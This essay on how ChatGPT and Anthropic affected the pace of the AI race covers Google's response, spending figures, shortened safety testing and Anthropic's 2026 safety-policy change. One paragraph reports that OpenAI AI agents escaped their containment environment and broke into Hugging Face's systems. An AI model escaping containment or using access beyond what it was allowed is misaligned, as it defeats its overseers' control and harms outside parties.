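Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Grant and Metz, who had obtained a memo and an audio recording, reported that Pichai had disrupted the work of many groups to respond. Google moved people from research, Trust and Safety (the department that deals with harmful uses of its products) and other teams to help develop and release AI prototypes and products in time for a conference in May.

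"I did not issue a code red," Pichai told the podcast Hard Fork in 2023, although he allowed that others had probably sent emails using the words. Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search* reports that he confirmed telling teams to move urgently. He also said Google had known how capable OpenAI was but hadn't expected users to like ChatGPT so much. Later, at a Salesforce conference, he acknowledged the pressure inside Google and gave OpenAI credit for launching first, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. The disagreement over who said "code red" doesn't affect whether ChatGPT made Google hurry.

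Google gave its staff 100 days to build a competitor, according to Quartz's summary of a Wired investigation. It introduced Bard in February 2023 with an advertisement in which the chatbot got a fact wrong. Even under this pressure, Google held back its best models. Bard ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, and Pichai said the company was deliberately waiting before connecting it to more capable models.

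Microsoft released a version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology at almost the same time. Nadella called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and hoped it would come out and show that it could dance. "And I want people to know that we made them dance," he said, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). He was talking about market share in search, not AGI, but Microsoft can't credibly call Google's reaction an accident, because it set out to provoke one.

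In April 2023 Google merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind and put Demis Hassabis in charge. Pichai said combining them would significantly accelerate Google's progress. The timing suggests that ChatGPT was a cause, but the labs had been competing for computing power since long before then, which gave Google a good reason to merge them anyway. The merger left the field with one fewer lab, but the main change was that Google put more of its money and staff into a single family of models, Gemini.

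In a June 2026 talk published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis said he would have preferred to build AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the best researchers could test each step and criticise one another's ideas. In the meantime, they could have released specialised tools such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He said chatbots "changed that" by turning AI into a commercial technology that companies could scale up with engineering and money.

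Hassabis guessed that AGI would have arrived perhaps ten years later under his plan. He was comparing the real world with what he would have done with "a magic wand", so his guess is not an estimate of how much ChatGPT sped up AGI. His plan required nearly everyone to cooperate, and they hadn't done so before ChatGPT. He also didn't blame OpenAI alone. He said the one scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how well transformers learned language from the internet, without any experience of acting in the world. If that is the real cause, any company that sold a good chatbot could have set off the same race.

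Hassabis isn't a neutral source, either. His biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is consumed with winning.

### China's response

Baidu, China's largest search company, was also promoting its language technology when Google and Microsoft made their announcements in February 2023, according to *Search War!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Baidu introduced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, that March, and Alibaba introduced one in April. Both were released within months of ChatGPT, so it is reasonable to suppose that ChatGPT determined their timing.

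It is harder to credit ChatGPT with starting Chinese work on large language models, since Chinese developers had responded to GPT-3 with PanGu-α two years earlier. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models alarmed American investors in January 2025, was founded in 2023, but the hedge fund behind it had bought thousands of Nvidia's AI chips before ChatGPT came out. Both governments evidently thought AI was important before then too, and the American government had begun restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release.

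### How much of the spending did ChatGPT cause?

Technology companies don't separate AI from the rest of their capital spending (what they spend on buildings and equipment), but the totals still give a sense of how sharply spending changed. In this table, the annual figures for Alphabet (Google's parent company) and the combined figures up to 2024 come from company accounts. The combined figure for 2025 comes from a 2026 report by Tom's Hardware, and the plans for 2026 come from Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, published in October.

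| Year | Alphabet | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $25 billion | About $130 billion |
| 2022 | $31 billion | About $150 billion |
| 2023 | $32 billion | About $150 billion |
| 2024 | $53 billion | About $230 billion |
| 2025 | $91 billion | About $410 billion |
| 2026 (plans) | Up to $205 billion | Up to $740 billion |

In the first full year after ChatGPT, total spending barely changed, partly because Amazon was spending less on warehouses, which its figures include, and partly because data centres take time to plan and build. Spending boomed from 2024, and companies kept exceeding their own plans. Early in 2025, for example, Alphabet expected to spend $75 billion that year, but it spent about a fifth more. By July 2026 Google's cash flow had turned negative, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026).

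Private investors reacted sooner. According to Stanford University's AI Index, they put $25.2 billion into generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) in 2023, nearly eight times as much as in 2022. But total private investment in AI fell that year, so ChatGPT seems at first to have redirected money within the field more than it attracted new money.

The four companies' spending was already growing before ChatGPT, by almost a fifth between 2021 and 2022. If it had kept growing by 20% a year, it would be about $310 billion in 2026. That is less than half of the 2026 total, so on that assumption the rest is due to something that happened after 2022.

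ChatGPT was clearly part of the reason large technology companies spent more on computing, and at Microsoft the connection is documented. In January 2023 Altman told Nadella that ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, which was all OpenAI's computers could handle, and that 50 million people had been turned away when they tried to sign up. Serving them meant buying more hardware. Microsoft's investment commitments to OpenAI were $13 billion, but by the middle of 2026 its total spending related to OpenAI, including infrastructure and hosting, was more than $100 billion. There is no comparable evidence for Amazon or Meta.

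Later successes also drew in money. Investors in 2026 were looking at AI agents that could do long programming tasks, and a company might have built those without any chatbot craze. An alternative to extending the old trend is therefore to ask when some other product would have started the same boom. If it had come a year later, the four companies would be spending about $410 billion in 2026 instead of $740 billion. ChatGPT would then be responsible for $330 billion of this year's spending, but only because it moved the whole boom forward by one year. With a delay of six months, the difference would be about half as large. (Both delays are invented.)

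More spending doesn't bring AGI proportionally closer. Computing capacity used to answer users' questions can't train a new model at the same time. Brin also told his Stanford audience that better algorithms had contributed more to AI over the past decade than increases in scale, which get more attention because people can see the data centres. If he is right, AI has sped up less than the spending figures suggest. But the extra money also pays for researchers and experiments that produce better algorithms, so spending and algorithmic progress can't be separated completely.

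### Did rivalry make companies less careful?

Google's reassignment of Trust and Safety staff in 2022 is the earliest documented sign of a reaction. It could mean that fewer people were checking existing products, or that Google wanted people with safety experience to work on the new ones. Bard's mistake suggests haste, and so do the pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers that Google's Gemini produced in February 2024. But Google then withdrew the image feature until August, even though the public still saw OpenAI as ahead. A company can evidently withdraw a product during a race, at least when the fault is public and embarrassing.

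Two OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on social media. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Altman said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but accepted that he probably hadn't emailed it about this release. Toner said she was used to the board being badly informed, which suggests that this poor oversight was a general habit at OpenAI and makes it hard to blame any particular rival.

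The evidence about testing is more direct. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing looks competitive, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI chose the date because of the conference.

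The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine its newest models, instead of the months they once had. Its sources blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If so, a test lasting a few days could easily have missed them. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. Automation can save time when testers already know what to look for, but it helps less in finding dangers nobody has thought of.

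These reports are good evidence that OpenAI tested for less time. The claim that rivals caused this is based on what anonymous insiders believed, which is some evidence, but weaker than a memo like Scott's. By contrast, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out, then worked on it for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. It did so while Google was in the middle of its code red, so being in a race didn't immediately make OpenAI rush.

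Also in April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards dangerous models need. The revised version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, make the adjustment public, judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

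This makes some sense, because withholding a dangerous ability prevents less harm if a careless company already offers it. But if a lab only has to be more careful than the least careful company, its standards depend on that company's behaviour. If two labs both have such a rule, each can justify lowering its standards by citing the other's last reduction. The framework's limit on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met the limit. Anthropic later loosened its commitments too, when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

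OpenAI declared its own "code red" in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals. In a memo, Altman promised a new reasoning model the following week and said ChatGPT still needed major improvements, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI was trying to raise another $100 billion at the time, so falling behind could hurt its fundraising. Competition from Google is well documented as the cause of the code red, but there is little evidence about how it affected safety. The short deadline left little time for extra testing, but the model must have been nearly finished already, and no published account shows that OpenAI skipped a test because of the memo.

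Pressure doesn't always make a company faster, either. Google had caught up quickly in 2025, but in July 2026 Axios reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and that low morale at Google DeepMind was contributing to delays. An engineer told Fortune (2026) that when something wasn't working, Google's usual solution was "a huge reorg".

### The calls to slow down together

In March 2023, thousands of people, including Musk, signed an open letter asking labs to pause work on their most advanced systems for six months. Mollman (2023) reported that Pichai declined to commit to the pause. Musk launched xAI less than four months after the letter.

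By September 2026 some of the people running AI research were asking for restraint. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, warned that a genuine loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes a growing belief among AI executives and researchers that they can't safely slow the race on their own and need governments, rivals or outside institutions to slow it for everyone.

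That June, Hassabis had described the obstacle as a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that spends longer on safety falls behind one that doesn't. He called for light, fast-changing regulation, because rules written two years earlier would already be out of date. He also described a race between the United States and China, on top of the one between companies. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, cited competition with China as the reason for refusing to slow down: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

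Alex Bores, a New York legislator, doubted that the labs meant what they said. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states that would have required independent audits. The criticism is strong because an audit required of every lab would also constrain OpenAI's competitors, which avoids the disadvantage a lab faces when it slows down alone. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments didn't yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents.

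OpenAI had also just shown that it could slow down by itself. In August, it paused parts of its frontier development after some of its AI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the following month.

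## Anthropic: a company founded to be safer that now leads

People who think their lab has become careless can stay and argue, or leave and start another. In 2021 a group of OpenAI researchers left and founded Anthropic. A dispute over safety can therefore add a competitor to the race even if nobody involved wants to speed it up.

### Why the founders left

According to Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, Dario Amodei argued that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that it could use its lead to make them safe. OpenAI instead opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. Amodei and others complained to board members that Altman had decided on the release and the Microsoft deal in advance, while letting people who disagreed believe they still had a say.

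They also felt they had to leave soon. The scaling laws several of them had helped discover implied that each generation of models would cost more to train than the last, so a new company that waited would find it harder to catch up. "If we wanted to leave and do something, we're on a clock," one person involved told Hao.

Hao concludes that the split was about power as well as safety, because Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed. The two motives are hard to separate, since anyone who doesn't trust Altman with AGI has a safety reason to want control of it. Altman and Musk reasoned similarly about Google in 2015. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 says Hao isn't a reliable source on the company, but hasn't explained what she got wrong.

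After the split, OpenAI still had Microsoft's money and could hire replacements, while Anthropic raised money of its own, so there were soon two full labs. In a simple model of a discovery race, dividing one lab's staff between two labs without new hires would have changed nothing. OpenAI had also lost some of the senior people most likely to object to a hasty release.

Other people have left OpenAI to found AI companies since then. Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025.

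### The theory behind the company

Anthropic set out its founding theory in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It argued that safety researchers need frontier models because the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and because some safety methods, such as debate between AIs, work only on large models. Christiano's experience supports the second reason, since debate turned out to need far larger models than he had expected.

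Anthropic acknowledged that this was risky. It wrote that it had to avoid a situation in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies", but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

This is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to large models, but they already had that at OpenAI and DeepMind. To justify a new company, the founders also had to believe that neither lab would put safety first. Their experience with Altman had convinced them that OpenAI wouldn't.

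The theory had two other parts. Amodei hoped for a "race to the top", in which a successful company with strict safety rules would push its competitors to adopt similar ones and give governments something to build on. And if making advanced AI safe proved impossible, Anthropic would collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world could stop developing it.

All of this required Anthropic to stay near the frontier, which was expensive. In April 2023, a month after *Core views on AI safety* came out, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months.

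### The chatbot Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022. It used Claude for safety research and didn't release it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By March 2023 Anthropic had begun offering Claude to users, and explained that the gap between Claude and other public systems had narrowed.

Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in the summer of 2022 is the best evidence that its caution slowed anything down. A release then might have started the chatbot boom several months earlier. The actual delay was probably shorter, because Anthropic was little known and lacked the hardware to serve millions of people. Still, it gave up the chance to be first with a hugely popular product, which suggests that its leaders meant what they said about races.

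The delay also ended as soon as a rival went ahead. A company that holds back alone can delay a new kind of product only until another company is ready to sell one.

### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

Several people say Amodei told them Anthropic would keep holding back. Dustin Moskovitz, one of its first investors, came away believing it had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to raise the standard before catching up. Nishad Singh, a former executive at FTX, which also invested early, reportedly had the same impression as Moskovitz. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a discussion of the company's 2023 statement,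 had heard from an employee that Anthropic wanted to be near the front of the pack but "not at the actual front".

Nobody has produced a written promise by Anthropic not to release the best model in the world. In *Core views on AI safety*, the company said that it generally didn't publish its capability research because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, but neither statement rules out such a release.

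Anthropic's staff have mostly replied that the company never committed to not advancing the state of the art. Evan Hubinger, one of its safety researchers, said that before he joined, he never got the impression that it would avoid doing so. He understood the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models, and said the company's later safety policy had made that strategy more definite. Other employees told a LessWrong writer that the company might have generally been trying to stay behind a couple of years earlier, but that this was never an explicit policy.

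Amodei probably described something like this plan in 2022, since an investor and an independent writer recall it in similar terms. It is much less clear that he promised to keep to it whatever other companies did. He spoke to Branwen a month before ChatGPT came out, and a plan to let others go first may have looked very different afterwards. But the impression that Anthropic would let others go first was useful to the company when it was raising money from people who feared a race. Its critics have also found no announcement that the plan had changed, so their complaint is fair even if nobody lied.

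A public, written promise, unlike a private understanding with a few investors, might have slowed the race a little by giving OpenAI less reason to fear that Anthropic would overtake it.

### From Claude 3 to first place

The dispute became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3. *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a LessWrong post, defended the release. A critic replying to the post compared Moskovitz's account with Anthropic's launch announcement, in which the company said that the new models set "new industry benchmarks". The announcement probably overstated the advance. Another commenter pointed out that, apart from one difficult science test, Claude 3 did little better than GPT-4 and worse than a newer version of GPT-4.

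Anthropic's position changed gradually:

| Date | Release | How it compared |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Claude 2, which could read 100,000 tokens at once | Weaker than GPT-4, but ChatGPT could read only about 33,000 tokens |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Roughly level with GPT-4; popular with programmers working on large projects |
| October 2024 | A test version of an agent that operates a computer | The first of its kind, though it worked poorly |
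| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | Ahead of all rivals |

In September 2025 Musk said that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". By July 2026 he had changed his mind, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). He wrote, "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic," and added that no company had released a model as good as Mythos or Fable. Three Anthropic models topped Artificial Analysis's list that week.

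The original post, *Anthropic AI made the right call*, argues that a strong rival to OpenAI could reduce investment in AI. If OpenAI alone had the best model, it could charge high prices, and investors would know which company to back. With several equal companies, investors can't tell which will win and expect lower profits. The economics is sound, and Gilbert describes a similar effect, but investors haven't behaved this way. Spending on data centres has grown every year since Claude 3 came out, and Anthropic's initial public offering on 19 November 2026 raised more than $81 billion, the most ever raised in an IPO.

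Anthropic can't defend Mythos and Fable by saying, as it once could, that it was only keeping up with other labs. If no other company had a model as good in June 2026, Anthropic brought that capability forward by however long its closest rival would have needed to match it. That was probably a matter of months, but Moskovitz thought the company had committed not to do this.

### The charge of "moderate accelerationism"

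Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at the AI Safety Camp programme, argued in 2025 that Anthropic's founders had acted from the start as "moderate accelerationists". He meant that they kept choosing actions that sped up AI and justifying them with flawed safety arguments. He said he was presenting one side of the case.

Ellen's argument begins at OpenAI, where Amodei's circle worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3. In early 2019, Bill Gates was the last important person at Microsoft who doubted that it should invest in OpenAI. He wasn't impressed by video games or robot hands and wanted an AI that could read books and answer questions about them. That April, researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which persuaded him just enough for the deal to go through. Ellen argues that without that work on language models, Microsoft might not have invested its $1 billion, and OpenAI might have lacked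 the computing power for GPT-3.

This is plausible, though Kevin Scott's email to Gates and Nadella two months later shows that fear of Google was also pushing Microsoft to invest in AI. A good demonstration may have had more influence on which lab Microsoft backed than on whether it spent the money on AI.

Ellen also denies that somebody else would soon have done the same. He relies on Hao's reporting that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, couldn't get Google's leaders to combine their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them. But Google announced its very large PaLM model seven months before ChatGPT, so it was already building language models, even though it had not made them the centre of its business. That makes it hard to accept Ellen's guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

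He is more convincing about the overhang argument, that using hardware early prevents a sudden jump later. It is based on the assumption that the supply of chips is fixed, but using up the spare hardware led companies to produce much more of it. Microsoft built more data centres to serve OpenAI, and Nvidia made more chips to fill them.

Ellen sees a pattern in how the labs began. People who distrusted DeepMind under Google founded OpenAI, and people who distrusted OpenAI under Altman founded Anthropic. Each time, the founders recruited engineers and raised early money by talking about safety, then came to depend on a large technology company. He concludes that supporting Anthropic was a mistake, and that calling it less reckless than OpenAI is faint praise.

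The largest gap in his case is Anthropic's technical safety research, whose details he skips because he thinks none of it was important enough to justify the speed-up. Anyone who thinks the research was that valuable will reach a different verdict from the same history.

The employee who criticised Hao also thought many of Ellen's facts were wrong and disagreed about whether Anthropic had published important safety research. He found the essay too one-sided to answer in detail, but said he had private information and would have quit years ago if he agreed with Ellen. Outsiders can't check that, but he also set conditions that they can check. He said he would resign if, among other things, Anthropic severely or wilfully violated its safety policy or misled the public about it. In 2026 another participant asked him what would count as a violation if the change Anthropic made that February didn't.

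### The 2026 change to the safety policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy divided models into AI Safety Levels and set out safeguards for each. Anthropic committed to pausing a model's development and release if the model was about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready. The third version of the policy, on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards.

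The company's main reason is competition with other developers. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Futurism reported. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

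In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its tests hadn't produced the clear warnings it had hoped for. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk of their helping someone make a weapon was low, but these results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This is a serious problem for the founding theory, because a company needs convincing evidence to warn others effectively.

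Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that unilateral commitments to pause had never been a good idea, and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made one. He said the old policy had put enormous pressure on the company to find that its models lacked dangerous abilities, because finding otherwise could have forced a damaging pause. He had felt that pressure himself, though he didn't think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

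Karnofsky also rejects the common description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat another lab's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, Anthropic can't restrain them by setting an example. Hassabis, who does describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, evidently believes that more of his competitors would welcome a joint slowdown.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old commitment was also conditional, because a footnote let the company relax its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. Williams and Freund also value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the overall danger of its models, including some it uses only internally,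 every three to six months.

The new reasoning is probably sincere, but it undermines the original case for the company. Anthropic's founders knew in 2021 that rivals might not slow down, but they argued that a careful lab at the frontier could lead the others to be more careful. If the least careful developers set the pace, a careful lab still adds a competitor by joining the race and does much less good.

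Under the new policy, Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. This resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can be more cautious as its lead grows. Within five months of the new policy, even Musk was calling Anthropic the leader. This part of the policy should be easy to test, because Anthropic's Risk Reports should show whether it gives up any of that lead for safety.

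### Did rivals copy its safety practices?

Other companies have imitated Anthropic, as one would expect in a race to the top. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a few months of Anthropic's first one. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have done so, and note that the policies became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic says some companies have also built filters like its own to block questions about bioweapons.

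Anthropic was the first to publish such a policy, but it wasn't the only cause. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed the idea with Karnofsky in 2023 and pitched it to companies, so another lab might have gone first. The British government also asked leading developers to set out their policies before its AI Safety Summit that November. OpenAI and DeepMind therefore had a reason to publish even if they didn't care what Anthropic did. (Anthropic had been promoting the idea to British officials, so it may deserve some credit for the request too.)

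Karnofsky makes a good argument for having a frontier lab try these things. In his experience, governments find it much easier to require what some company already does than what no company has tried. A non-profit can write a policy, but it can't show that a business can operate under it.

Rivals can also copy loopholes. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the footnote that let it relax its safeguards if a competitor moved ahead without equivalent ones. Six months later OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework, though nobody has shown that it took the idea from Anthropic. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use the 2026 change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing anything like the Risk Reports.

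The copied policies have probably strengthened safeguards more than they have slowed development. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with making its models much harder to trick into helping with weapons. He doesn't believe such a policy would get any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's share sale, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, "yet races to build it first". They accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety led the effort, and more than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott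 and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

The signatories have very different views about how fast AI should advance. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed, as did the leaders of several groups that want to pause AI. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI under the name Beff Jezos, also signed. The signatories can agree that Anthropic shouldn't have so much power without agreeing that it brought AGI closer. Geoffrey Irving, who had helped spread the idea of scaling from OpenAI to DeepMind, signed too.

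The charge of racing is fair, since Anthropic leads the field and is still developing better models. But the company announced the February change and explained it at length, so "quietly" better describes an earlier episode. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level's safeguards, and *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused it of breaking the promise. An employee replied that the policy did specify which abilities would put a model at the fourth level. That was true, but Anthropic had never clearly defined the safeguards such a model would need.

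Anthropic's record on regulation is mixed. In 2024 it opposed the first version of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and asked legislators to remove penalties that would apply before an AI had caused any harm. It gave lukewarm support to the amended version, and the governor vetoed the bill. Anthropic says that rules for every developer would solve the problem that stops it from pausing alone. Williams and Freund reply that by this logic Anthropic should push much harder for such rules.

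Anthropic had already given its main answers in February, when it defended the change to its pledges, and in *Core views on AI safety*, which argued that careful people have to work at the frontier. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged the opposite in a post called "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies".

One of Anthropic's supporters had answered that advice in the discussion of Ellen's essay. He argued that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, the main effect is that less worried people will build it, and any delay is small by comparison. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, and the 100 who are worried resign. The lab loses a tenth of its researchers until it can replace them, but it also loses everybody who would have objected to a dangerous release. Losing those objectors matters only if the lab listens to them. Anthropic's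 founders had decided by 2021 that OpenAI didn't, and when they left, they kept building AI.

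## Would it have happened anyway? Estimates of the time gained

Even people who think AI would have arrived anyway don't usually claim that the founders changed nothing. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a commenter told Christiano that his work on RLHF had made no difference if others would have developed it without him. "Doing things sooner matters a lot," he replied, adding that this is the main effect anything has in most of science and engineering. So the replaceability debate is about how long others would have taken. Estimates range from a few days to several years, partly because they concern different things, such as one researcher's work, one product or a whole company.

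### The case for replaceability

Chips would get cheaper even if nobody were trying to build AGI, because people also buy them for games, phones and office software. Meta matched GPT-3 in 2022 for only $1.7 million, largely because it used newer chips that Nvidia had designed before GPT-3 came out. A company unwilling to spend more than $2 million on a model could therefore have built its own GPT-3 by 2022, if its managers had thought it worth building.

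Google is the company most likely to have done it first. Its researchers invented the transformer, and Christiano points out that they were ordinary language researchers with no special interest in AI risk. Google announced the chatbot Meena in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, then LaMDA in May 2021 and PaLM in April 2022. Meena is the best evidence of the three because GPT-3 can't have inspired it, although GPT-2 might have.

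Google didn't want to release its chatbots Meena and LaMDA, but two engineers who had worked on them, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. They opened their own chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Meta had released its chatbot BlenderBot 3 that August. So the public would have been talking to large language models in 2022 even if OpenAI had kept ChatGPT to itself. But neither product led Google to declare a "code red", as ChatGPT did. And in November 2022 Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientists, after three days of criticism. Without OpenAI, Google would probably have built similar models but been in much less of a hurry to sell them.

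Inventors also often have the same idea at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. AI has plenty of examples. In 2018 four groups published methods for training a model on ordinary text first and then adapting it to particular tasks. Two published before OpenAI released GPT-1, and Google followed with BERT four months after it. Christiano writes in his 2023 essay *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that within two months of GPT-3's release, several people independently discovered "chain of thought", which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

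These cases are weaker evidence for the founders' defenders than they might seem. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could try chain of thought in an afternoon, but only because OpenAI had already paid for GPT-3. Several people tend to discover an idea that costs little to test, while a $12 million bet that most experts think is unwise may have only one taker for some time.

By 2024 the leading labs looked replaceable. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, uses an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score. In July 2024 Meta's best open model scored one point below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a year later xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all stopped in 2024, they would have delayed the field by months at most. But Meta and xAI were following an approach that others had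 shown to be profitable, and Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had also founded xAI. The scores are therefore weak evidence about who would have built large language models in 2018.

### Could only OpenAI have done it?

Karen Hao takes the opposite view in her book, writing that "everything OpenAI did was the opposite of inevitable" and that the enormous costs and the dangerous race could only have come from where they did. She points to OpenAI's billionaire backers, its unusual ideology, and Altman's ambition, connections and talent for raising money. Wink (2025), reviewing the book, mentions a Chinese researcher who told Hao that nobody outside Silicon Valley could have raised over $1 billion in the same way.

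In a footnote to *What just happened?*, Ngo replies that Hao is wrong to think large language models could only have come from OpenAI, because she doesn't take Moore's law seriously enough. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) This is a good reply to her claim about the models, but Hao was also writing about the costs and the race. Cheaper chips might have led to the same models later, with less spending and less panic.

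Cheaper chips alone would also have taken a long time to make GPT-3 affordable. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of GPU computation a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years. GPT-3 used about 3,600 times as much compute as GPT-1, which is nearly 12 doublings. A lab that never raised its budget above the cost of GPT-1 would have waited about 30 years to train GPT-3.

Google had already spent far more than that budget. GPT-3 took only three times as much compute as Google's Meena. If Google had kept spending the same amount and waited for cheaper chips, it would have matched GPT-3's compute after about four years, in early 2024. Even modest budget growth would have got it there sooner. Four years is therefore a reasonable upper limit on GPT-3's lead over Google, assuming Google had kept the project going.

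So Hao overstates her case when she writes that nobody else could have done it. The Chinese researcher's remark doesn't rule out Google, since Google is a Silicon Valley company with more money than OpenAI had. But Hao is right that somebody had to choose to spend the money, and Ngo's appeal to Moore's law doesn't show when anyone else would have chosen to.

### What the data on compute can show

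If the founders had a large effect, it should show in how much compute developers used. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, who work with Epoch AI, tracked this in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every 20 months before about 2010 and roughly every six months afterwards. In late 2015 a separate group of very large models appeared that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the others, and compute in that group then doubled about every ten months.

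On a graph of these figures, a one-off gain would look like a step, with the line jumping and then continuing at its old slope. A lasting increase in pace would make the line steeper. The large models of late 2015 do look like a step, and the timing could suggest a link to OpenAI, which launched in December 2015.

OpenAI can't have started the new group, which began with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo beat a professional player in October 2015, two months before OpenAI existed. Worried investors may still deserve some of the blame, because they had paid for DeepMind's early years. But by 2015 Google owned DeepMind and supplied its computers, and Google was soon training a very large translation system of its own. Google was rich and had huge data centres, so it might have started using them for AI at about that time whoever had founded DeepMind.

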